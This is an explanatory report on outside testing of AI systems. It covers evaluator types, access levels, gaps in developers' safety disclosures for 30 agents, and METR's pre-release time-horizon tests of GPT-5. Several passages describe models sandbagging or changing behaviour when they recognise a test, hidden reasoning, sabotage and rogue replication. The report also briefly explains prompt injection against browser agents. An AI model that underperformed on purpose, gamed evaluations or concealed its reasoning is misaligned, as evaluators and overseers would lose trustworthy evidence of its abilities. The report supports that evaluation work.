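# Third-party testing of AI systems as evidence for risk assessment

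## What third-party testing is and who does it

Third-party testing is the examination of an AI system, or of its developer's safety claims, by a person or organization other than the developer, called the evaluator. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also test their own models before release and report the results in a system card published alongside the model. Outside evaluators are used because developers have a commercial interest in the results and do not employ every specialist they would need.

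The results help people assess risk, which means judging how likely an AI system is to cause serious harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, and how bad the harm would be. Lawmakers, insurers and customers make these judgements with little evidence of their own. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that in late September 2026 executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a document that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. How much the public could learn from this work depends on what the evaluators test, how much they get to see and what they are allowed to publish.

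"Third-party" is a weaker term than "independent". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reserves "independent" for evaluators who choose their own methods, interpret their own results and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers. It also requires that they be able to repeat the tests and keep testing over the years. Many third-party tests fall short of this standard. For example, OpenAI has its outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish for confidentiality and accuracy (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025).

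### Five forms of outside test

A capability test measures what a model can do. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it gave several outside groups early versions of the model. The tests included the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on practical laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, built it. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do without being told to, such as deceive its user.

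In a safeguard test, testers check whether the measures against harmful use work. The safeguards have to be on for this, whereas capability tests work best with them off. Anthropic uses filters called constitutional classifiers, which read prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. It gave several versions of these filters to two government bodies to attack, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses.

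Sometimes the outsider reviews the developer's methods instead of running tests. OpenAI arranged such a review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) anyone can download. OpenAI was worried that a malicious user might retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or hacking, so it tried to do this itself and asked outside assessors to criticise the attempt. The exchange took several weeks and led OpenAI to change its procedure. OpenAI also published its reasons for rejecting some of the recommendations. It argued that a review was appropriate because few organisations outside the large developers could have run the experiment. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, similarly reviewed a risk report, which is a document that presents evidence and reasoning about how large a given risk is. Anthropic had written the report about the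 chance that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage.

An incident investigation starts after something has gone wrong. In August 2026, METR published its findings on how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July. Investigators work from logs and transcripts of a real event, so the usual doubt about whether a test resembles real-world conditions doesn't apply.

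An audit checks a developer or a system against a stated standard, claim or law. Audits are well established in information security, where companies, including some leading AI developers, hire auditors to certify them under schemes such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that AI-specific checks, such as those on the protection of model weights, are much less developed, so a SOC 2 certificate provides little evidence about whether a model is dangerous. Laws are only starting to require audits of AI risks themselves. Illinois will require them of large developers from 2028.

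Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust. They count METR's review of the sabotage report among the first to reach level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

### Why a result for the model need not hold for the product

The model is the trained network, and the system is the product built on it, including its standing instructions, tools, filters and monitoring. Results from testing either one may not hold for the other.

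A chatbot may refuse a dangerous question because a filter blocks it, even though the underlying model can answer it. Someone who tests only the chatbot will rate the model as harmless, but a user may find a way around the filter. Conversely, a model that fails a task by itself may succeed once a developer gives it tools and software that lets it plan, act and check its work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such "scaffolding" can change performance considerably even when the model stays the same. OpenAI writes in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user would. Such tests are a poor guide to how an agent performs when it works alone for hours.

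Whether an AI system needs outside evaluation also depends on how it is used. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, give the example of a model that both drafts emails and screens job applicants, where only the screening may call for outside evaluation. They want every finding to state the version tested, its tools, its permitted uses and what the evaluator left out, and to expire when any of these changes.

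Developers often change AI systems after release by retraining models, altering how several copies of a model work together, or making the software cheaper to run. Models have changed while evaluators were testing them, and Brundage and colleagues also report that some providers quietly substituted a weaker version when their servers were overloaded. Pre-release tests have a similar problem because the developer may keep training the model until launch. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, told NPR that each step from model to system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result.

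### Who the evaluators are

The field is small. Brundage and colleagues put dedicated safety evaluation of the most capable models at a few hundred full-time staff worldwide.

| Kind of evaluator | Examples | Who pays | What they usually test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | UK AISI, US CAISI | Taxpayers | Misuse in biology, chemistry and hacking; safeguards |
| Nonprofits | METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research, Transluce | Philanthropy; some also accept payment or free model use from developers | One specialty each: autonomous work (METR), biology (SecureBio), deception (Apollo), model internals (Transluce) |
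| Commercial firms | Irregular, Gray Swan, Haize Labs; conventional security auditors | Mostly the developer | Hacking ability, resistance to attacks on safeguards, information security |
| Academics | Princeton's HAL group | Universities, grants, developers' usage credits | Benchmarks and new test methods, mostly on models already public |
| Uninvited researchers | Individuals with ordinary accounts | Often nobody; sometimes a bounty for a reported flaw | Flaws in the product as sold |

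The organizations in the table differ a good deal in size. UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has 21 to 50 people and Apollo has 15 to 20.

Nine countries and the European Union also cooperate through a network of government institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI. According to UK AISI, the document is the network's first guidance of this kind. Members do not necessarily test models themselves. Adan and colleagues reviewed the network's three published joint exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise had also run the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for one exercise and translated test data into Kiswahili,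 but there is no record of it running a model.

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, in cash or in free use of its models, and states that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline it. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and its free use of released ones give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. This conflict of interest seems harder to remove, because an evaluator can refuse payment but can't test an unreleased model unless the developer grants access. The arrangement that Anthropic announced in September 2026, in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture work inside the company, involves a more obvious commercial tie, because Accenture also promotes the use of Anthropic's products to businesses.

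Uninvited researchers have no obligations to the developer and can publish when they like. They also risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, since finding a flaw often means breaking the terms of use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions one proposed remedy, a "safe harbour" agreement under which companies promise not to pursue researchers who act in good faith. An ordinary account can be better than approved access for some tests. For example, a tester whose activity the company has already approved can't find out whether it would notice a criminal who spreads an attack over several accounts.

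### Black box, grey box, white box

With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next word or word fragment. White-box access exposes all the internals, including the activations (the values the network computes as it runs) and the gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output).

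Evaluators can run better tests when they have more access to a model. With log-probabilities, they can estimate the chance of a rare answer directly, whereas a black-box tester would have to ask the same question thousands of times and count how often the answer appears. White-box methods have uncovered behaviour that questioning alone missed, though the evidence comes from models with public weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which an outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. Developers have reason to be cautious about giving more access, because log-probabilities alone can reveal a model's size and parts of its design.

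Sources also define these labels differently. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Brundage and colleagues class access to this "chain of thought" as grey-box, while Charnock and colleagues class it as black-box. Charnock and colleagues also class access to "helpful-only" models, versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, as black-box. Brundage and colleagues put these models in a separate category, "outside-the-box", with source code and training data. So readers of a system card that reports "grey-box testing" can't tell what the evaluator could see unless the card lists it.

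Charnock and colleagues divide what testers receive into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. The information covers the training data, the product's set-up, and the developer's own test results and safeguards. They propose three Access Levels based on these parts, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
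|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, chain of thought and the option to switch filters off | Adds retraining on the evaluator's own data, log-probabilities, filter responses | Adds activations, gradients and direct access to the filters |
| Information | Standing instructions, sensitive topics in the training data, design of the safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Adds tool settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
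| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or when the release decision depends on the result |

The levels are meant to define the "appropriate" access that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code, asks developers to grant evaluators but doesn't specify. The 20 days come from the Code. Charnock and colleagues match their levels to its three standards ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative"). They acknowledge that others could read the Code differently and that they used only public information about what evaluators receive.

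Outside evaluators have often had much less time than Level 1 requires, even though its name, "black-box model access and minimal information", suggests a low bar. They had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, SecureBio agreed to five business days and reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but then got only four, a fifth of the Level 1 minimum.

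Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period, according to Charnock and colleagues, because log-probabilities give a steadier estimate from fewer attempts. But a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, remains very hard to find from outside, however many documents the developer provides. Testers with only four days also won't have time to read many documents.

### What a risk assessment needs from a test

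Several conditions must be met before a test result can support or undermine a developer's claim, such as the claim that its model cannot meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon.

A third-party test needs a claim specific enough for the test to contradict. Developers' claims about their safeguards are often too vague for this. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures something, from verification, which confirms a specific claim. They find that outsiders mostly do evaluation, partly because companies have given them so little to verify. The test must also be relevant to the claim. A model that answers every textbook question about pathogens may still be no use to someone working in a laboratory, and solving set hacking puzzles doesn't show that a model can break into a defended network.

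Readers need to know how a test was set up. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose: the system tested, its tools and the software around it, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on validity. The list is sensible, but system cards often leave out details of the method, and some do not name the evaluator.

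Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model to show the most it can do. They try better prompts, add tools, allow many attempts, remove the model's refusals or retrain it on relevant material. This effort matters because a model that completes a dangerous task can clearly do it, but a failure shows only that this much effort was not enough, and a determined criminal may have months to try. The worst behaviour found in a test is therefore a lower limit on the worst the model can do, and a quick test that finds nothing should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk.

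Models can also deliberately underperform when they detect a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI gave some evaluators of GPT-5 access to the model's chain of thought so that they could look for sandbagging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

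The last requirement is a statement of uncertainty, which can depend heavily on sample size. Suppose a model fails a task in all of 20 attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 14% would still fail all 20 about one time in twenty, so the result cannot exclude that rate at the usual 95% standard. Excluding a rate of 1% takes roughly 300 failures in a row. A confidence interval also accounts only for chance. It does not cover whether the task resembled the real danger or whether the evaluator tried hard enough, which are usually the bigger doubts.

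### What an outsider adds to the developer's own tests

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, gives the fullest account of how developers see third-party testing. The Forum is an industry body made up of the companies whose systems are being tested. The paper describes three roles for outside assessors.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor may rerun a test, typically one whose result was close to a danger threshold, and may find a scoring error or that a slight change of wording changes the result. Alternatively, the assessor may read the test design and the argument that leads from the results to a safety claim. The assessor can catch bad reasoning this way, but will miss faults that appear only when the test runs. Safeguards also may not work as the documents say they should.

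The Forum uses "robustness" to mean a new assessment that outside testers carry out with their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. A finding is more trustworthy when several groups reach it by different methods. The quality of this work depends on the testers' skill, and the Forum admits that even expert teams may miss attacks that surface only after release.

In supplementation, outside specialists help the developer build or run its internal tests. The Forum acknowledges that checking safety claims is not the main purpose of this work. A virologist who helps design a company's biology test probably improves it, but crediting her in the system card does not mean there was an independent check.

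The Forum says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work. Its members may have an interest in this view, but Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper outside scrutiny than the Forum does, share it. Outside testers have a fraction of the developer's staff and computing power. They work for days or weeks, whereas the developer can test throughout training and continues to monitor the model in use. But outsiders bring expertise the developer may lack, and their judgement does not depend on the launch date. In pre-release tests, UK AISI and CAISI have found problems that developers then fixed before launch.

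The industry's interest is clearer in the details. The Forum would give assessors only the minimum information necessary and let the developer decide the timing and depth of an assessment. One of its forms of third-party work, the open-ended assessment, can even involve the company's own employees if they are "sufficiently independent" of the team that ran the original tests. Such a review may be useful, but the people doing it work for the developer. Inviting an outsider at all is also mostly the developer's choice. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with outside evaluators, Google DeepMind used them without naming them, and Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent.

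## Thirty AI agents on the market: how many have published outside tests

Developers also largely decide what to tell the public about outside tests. The most detailed count of what they disclose comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), in which Staufer, Feng and colleagues reviewed the public information on 30 prominent agents, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio, as it stood on December 31, 2025. They found information about third-party testing for seven of them. The other 23 may also have been tested by outsiders, because the Index covers only public information.

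### How the researchers chose and recorded the agents

The researchers found 95 candidates by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to search for agents and then checking the results against existing lists. A product had to meet three sets of criteria to be included.

The first set of criteria concerned agency. The product had to be able to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal by making at least three tool calls on its own, change its surroundings (by editing files, for example), and handle loosely specified tasks of different kinds. The second set concerned prominence, and the product had to meet only one of several conditions, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Finally, the product had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. Claude Code qualified because people can also use it for work other than coding,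 but GitHub Copilot did not because it only writes code.

That left 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms. Browser agents operate web pages or a whole device for the user, and enterprise platforms let businesses set up agents to do office work. US companies make 21 of the 30 and Chinese companies make 5. The sample leans towards large companies and popular products, so the results may not hold for small developers. The sample also leaves out agents that AI companies use only internally.

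For each agent the researchers filled in 45 fields, or 1,350 in total, ranging from the price to the way a user can stop the agent. Eight fields concern safety:

- guardrails against harmful actions
- sandboxing, which means confining the agent to a closed-off environment
- the types of risk the developer evaluated
- the developer's own safety evaluations
- third-party testing
- benchmark results
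- bug bounties and other channels for reporting flaws
- known incidents

Seven authors each covered certain fields for all 30 agents, so that the same person judged what counted as third-party testing for every product. A second person reviewed every entry, and the group settled 37 discrepancies by discussion. They then used GPT-5.2 to search the web for mistakes and checked its suggestions by hand. They did not test any of the agents themselves.

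On December 12, 2025, the researchers sent the companies their draft entries and asked for corrections by January 11. They explained in the email that "None found" meant they had found no public information, so a company could have pointed out a published test they had missed. But only 23% replied, and only 4 of 30 sent substantive comments, so hardly any developer has confirmed that a "None found" entry is correct.

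### What the developers had published

For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no public results from the developer's own safety tests. Published internal tests were thus about as rare as published outside tests. Across the eight safety fields, 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty, compared with 92 of 1,110 (about 8%) in the rest of the Index. The companies described their prices, tools and interfaces in detail but published much less about safety.

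The 56% figure slightly overstates how much developers leave undisclosed, because it counts the incidents field as empty for the 22 agents with no known incidents. Developers can't disclose incidents that never happened. Excluding the incidents field lowers the share only to 54%.

Few developers write a system card for the agent rather than the model inside it. Staufer and colleagues list four products that have one: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. An agent's card can cover things that a model's card would leave out. For example, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers a version of the model for Codex, has separate sections on the agent's sandbox and network access.

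The count of four may be too high. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is not listed under that name among the 30 agents. For Claude Code, the Index cites the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. That card has a section on misuse of agents. Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues write that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated card.

The lack of agent-specific tests matters most for products that act with little supervision. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, 13 of the agents have "frontier levels of autonomy", and developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of these.

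### The outside tests on record

Staufer and colleagues do not list the seven agents in their text, but the paper and the Index's individual entries show some outside testing for six, which are Anthropic's Claude and the five in the table. The table draws on the entries for *ChatGPT*, *ChatGPT Agent*, *Codex* and *Claude Code*, and on the paper's case study of HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building sales and marketing agents.

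| Agent | Outside body | Subject of the test |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | SecureBio, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, METR | Biology; sandbagging; hacking; autonomous work |
| ChatGPT Agent | SecureBio | Biology, including red-teaming (deliberate attacks) |
| Codex | Irregular | Finding and exploiting software flaws, simulated network attacks, evading detection |
| Claude Code | Gray Swan, as designer of the benchmark | Attacks on a model that uses tools |
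| HubSpot Breeze | PacketLabs | Penetration test, a commissioned attempt to break into the system |

If Breeze is one of the seven, one agent is still missing from this list. The paper's totals also disagree slightly. At one point Staufer and colleagues write that third-party testing is documented for only three agents (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex), which can't be right, because their entries for ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code also describe outside testing. One of their charts shows 22 agents without information instead of 23. They repeat the figure of seven on the Index's website, and it is probably correct to within one or two.

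A bigger problem is what counts as a test of the agent. The researchers told annotators to leave out tests that covered only the underlying model, but the four tests listed for ChatGPT are tests of GPT-5, taken from that model's system card. Under a strict reading of the rule, ChatGPT would drop out and the count would be lower than seven.

A looser rule would greatly increase the number of agents counted as tested. Almost all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, except those from Chinese developers. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, runs only on OpenAI's models. If SecureBio's work on GPT-5 counts as outside testing of ChatGPT, it's hard to see why it shouldn't also count for other companies' products that use GPT-5. The count therefore depends heavily on how much we can learn about a product from a test of its model.

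Staufer complained in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026) that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model. But Staufer and colleagues also see an advantage in so many agents sharing a few models, since evaluators can focus on those few. Testing the shared models works for dangers that come mainly from a model's knowledge, such as help with a biological weapon, but less well for dangers that depend on which accounts an agent can log into.

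The tests in the table mostly address the first kind of danger. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Agent as a way to book appointments and make slideshows, but the outside testing in its entry is about biology. A user would learn little from it about whether the agent might give their card details to a fraudulent website. OpenAI did test for this sort of manipulation, but with internal datasets. Of the five, Gray Swan's benchmark comes closest to the ordinary risks of using an agent, although it is unclear from the entry who ran it.

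An agent counts towards the seven even if its developer discloses only that a test took place. HubSpot names PacketLabs as its tester but gives neither the method nor the results. A customer can't tell whether PacketLabs found serious flaws, or whether it examined the AI agent closely or only the software around it.

### Chat, browser and enterprise agents

The three types of product differ in how much of their safety information is public and in how much they do without the user's approval. Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy from level 1, where the user directs every step, to level 5, where the user can only watch.

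| | Chat | Browser | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Empty safety fields | 42 of 96 (44%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Usual autonomy | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | Levels 1–2 during set-up, 3–5 once running |
| Made by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google | 7 | 1 | 2 |

Chat products have the best record and tend to be the least autonomous. It is less certain whether browser agents or enterprise agents have the worst. When the University of Cambridge announced the results in February 2026, browser agents were slightly worse, at 64% compared with 63% for enterprise agents, but the paper's later version reverses the order. There are only five browser agents, so a single field changes their share by 2.5 percentage points.

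The developer seems to matter more than the type of product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make ten of the 30 agents, and at least five of those ten have some outside testing on record (ChatGPT, ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude and Claude Code). At most two of the other 20 agents do. Seven of the 12 chat products come from these three companies, which probably explains much of the chat products' lead. Two chat products from other developers, Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi OK Computer, each had information in only one of the eight safety fields. Claude Code, also a chat product, was the only agent with information in all eight.

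Even the three large companies do not disclose outside tests for all ten of their agents. Only seven agents in the whole Index have disclosed outside tests, so at least three of the ten have none.

Enterprise platforms are harder to test because the developer does not build the finished agent. HubSpot, for example, provides templates and OpenAI supplies the model, but the customer fills in the templates and chooses what triggers the agent. HubSpot therefore can't foresee every use, and its customers have no way to inspect the model. An outside test of the platform would have to assume a typical set-up, and its results might not apply to a customer who has switched off the approval step. Companies selling these platforms tend to present safety as data security and compliance, and to let customers choose the guardrails.

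Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, carries out tasks without giving the user a way to step in, and the researchers found no outside tests, safety evaluations or benchmark results for it. This is a concern because browser agents read pages that anyone could have written. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in such a page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. If the agent is logged into the user's email, the attacker may be able to read it.

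### Why 23 agents without information are not 23 untested agents

The home page of the AI Agent Index states that 23 of the 30 agents "have no third-party testing", whereas the paper's wording is "no third-party testing information". Leaving out "information" encourages readers to conclude that the agents were never tested by a third party. The researchers used only public sources. They wrote "None found" when they could find nothing, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. A developer that commissioned a thorough test but kept the report private would get "None found", as would a developer that had never considered testing.

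Some of the 23, including Comet, have certainly faced outside testers. Security researchers found several prompt injection flaws in Comet during 2025, including one that let an attacker extract data from services the user had connected. Staufer and colleagues describe these findings in the same case study that reports no documented third-party testing. They record such discoveries as incidents, so the count of 23 doesn't reflect the work of uninvited researchers. They also found that 18 of the 30 agents have a bug bounty or another channel for reporting flaws, which invites outsiders to look for problems but doesn't guarantee that anyone skilled has looked.

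Many of the 23 have had other kinds of outside scrutiny. The researchers recorded general compliance audits separately from third-party testing. Only five of the 30 agents had no compliance standard on record, so at least 18 of the 23 had one. The standards include information security schemes such as SOC 2, which provide little information about an agent's behaviour but do involve an outside check.

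Developers may also use evaluators without naming them, as Brundage and colleagues found at Google DeepMind. The researchers read only English and Mandarin sources, so they could have missed documents in other languages.

The 23 may still have been poorly tested, since a bug bounty may attract few people and private tests may not exist. By the end of 2025, a determined reader could find an outside test for fewer than a quarter of these products, even with two colleagues checking the work and an open invitation to the companies to respond. Customers and insurers have less time to look, and even a good private test is of little use to them.

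### How much detail the published results contain

The Index records whether information exists but does not assess its quality. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the chemical and biological benchmark sections of three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard that lists what a reader needs to know to judge such a test. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed available at the time. Two of the researchers usually scored each benchmark separately before all three agreed on a verdict, and they gave the companies a chance to object.

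Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one of the three reports, eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or the result that would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong. The totals above combine the best parts of all three reports, so the accounts of individual benchmarks met fewer criteria. The fullest account of any benchmark in the Claude 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and the fullest in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

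These omissions can hide a real change in what a model can do. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the same as its older model o1. OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, where the model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when the o3 report came out.

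Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons favors the model, because the experts took the harder version of the virology test. Still, a reader of the original report would not have known that the model was near expert level.

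The STREAM comparison covers benchmarks that developers reported themselves, some of them designed by outsiders. It leaves out red-teaming and experiments with human participants, and it covers models, while the Index covers agents. It does not measure how often developers disclose outside tests, but it suggests that a higher count in the Index would not be enough. A system card could fill an empty field just by saying that an outside firm tested the product, which would tell readers little about the risk.

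### Whether disclosure changed during 2026

The latest edition of the Index stops at the end of 2025. Comparing it with the 2024 edition doesn't reveal a trend, because the earlier edition covered 67 agents under broader criteria and Staufer and colleagues kept only nine of its fields unchanged. Two other regular surveys, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, assess companies instead of individual products, so a customer couldn't learn from a good rating for OpenAI or Google whether anyone outside the company had tested the agent they were about to buy.

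Leading AI companies have had more outside testing in 2026, including SecureBio's short assessment of GPT-6 Astra and the plan to place Accenture's evaluators inside Anthropic. These examples are weak evidence about the market as a whole, because OpenAI and Anthropic already had the most outside tests on record. The pledge that six companies signed in September is limited in the same way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the signatories, but at least 18 of the 23 agents with no information on outside testing come from other developers. A new count would show a substantial improvement only if companies such as Perplexity, Salesforce and Moonshot AI had started to publish outside tests of their agents.

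## METR's pre-release tests of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR has tested a series of OpenAI's models before release. In its tests of GPT-5 (published in August 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026), it used the same basic measure, the time horizon, to judge whether the model could do enough work by itself to be dangerous. METR got a fairly clear result for GPT-5, but its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of more than 20, and it did not consider any of them reliable.

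### How the time horizon works

The time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. METR assembles software and research tasks that a computer can score automatically. The original suite combined a new set of short tasks with RE-Bench and part of HCAST, two collections of longer ones, as METR (2026) recalls in its notes on the larger suite it has used since January 2026.
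2. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
3. The model attempts the same tasks, and METR works out how often it succeeds at each.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve falls to 50%.

The curve is logistic, so the chance of success falls slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as tasks get longer. One way to write it is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which p is one half) and k sets how steeply success falls.

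Two published figures for a model determine its whole curve. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put that model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These figures imply a k of about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. On this curve, Opus 4.5 has a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 30% chance of completing a 20-hour task. Because the decline is gradual, a model with a five-hour horizon will fail some short tasks and complete some very long ones.

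A horizon of five hours refers to how long a task would take a person, and the model may finish much sooner. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate shows nothing about reliability. He is right about most commercial uses, which need a higher success rate. But someone who wants to break into a network can try many times and needs to succeed only once, so a 50% rate may be enough to pose some of the dangers that METR studies.

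METR also needs tasks that the model fails. If a model solves nearly everything, there is little data to show the task length at which its success rate falls. This had become a problem by early 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval that ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

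Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that the tasks involve no other people or agents, rarely require the model to economise on resources and rarely penalise mistakes. METR's researchers listed these differences themselves. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small sample drawn from the researchers' own peers. If real work is harder than METR's tasks, a long horizon exaggerates what a model can do in practice, while a short one is more reassuring, because a model that fails tidy two-hour tasks will probably struggle with messy ones too.

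### Three weeks with GPT-5

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 took three weeks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). That is about 15 working days, compared with 20 in the EU's Code of Practice. METR tested gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model in GPT-5, which also includes a faster model and a router that chooses between them. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI gave its outside assessors early versions of gpt-5-thinking as well as the final launch candidates. The comparison covers all the assessors together, so METR may not have had every version.

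METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o3, had reached 1 hour 30 minutes, and the increase was in line with the long-term trend. METR also identified at least seven tasks in its suite that GPT-5 never completed, and was confident that these failures came from real limits of the model, not from faults in the tasks.

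In some assessments, METR could read the model's chain of thought. It ran an automated monitor over 789 attempts and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. The monitor was based on o4-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, so it might have missed subtle cases. When METR's staff read some of the reasoning, they found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach in response. In one run it correctly identified the METR task it was working on, though in others it guessed wrong.

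METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It also concluded, again tentatively, that the model was unlikely to be able to strategically mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or to spread copies of itself outside anyone's control ("rogue replication"). METR added that all three conclusions would probably still hold after some further development, up to an improvement about as large as the step from o3 to GPT-5.

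### Why the conclusion rested on OpenAI's assurances

METR acknowledged that its tests included no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, and that a sufficiently capable model could have deliberately undermined the tests. It thought this very unlikely for GPT-5, because doing so undetected would have required a sudden leap in ability. To judge whether such a leap had happened, METR needed to know how OpenAI had trained the model and what OpenAI's staff had seen.

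So METR asked OpenAI for background information. The system card summarises some of OpenAI's assurances under the three assumptions they support:

- **The training did not make the results misleading.** OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had not put direct training pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought.
- **There was no reason to expect a leap in the ability to sandbag or sabotage research.** OpenAI stated that the abilities METR measured fitted the trend for the amount of computing power used in training.
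- **OpenAI had no evidence that contradicted METR's.** It knew of no evidence against METR's main results, and of no elicitation techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve the model's performance.

The first assurance matters because METR used the chain of thought as evidence. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5 until its reasoning looked harmless, 789 clean transcripts would prove very little. Similarly, if OpenAI's engineers had software that let GPT-5 work far longer without losing track, 2 hours 15 minutes would understate what the model could do inside the company.

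An evaluator who can only run a model and read its reasoning can't check most of these statements. Specific assurances are still better than none, because an employee could later expose a false statement about training. METR considered the information valuable and said that it gave much higher confidence in the conclusions than in earlier pre-release evaluations.

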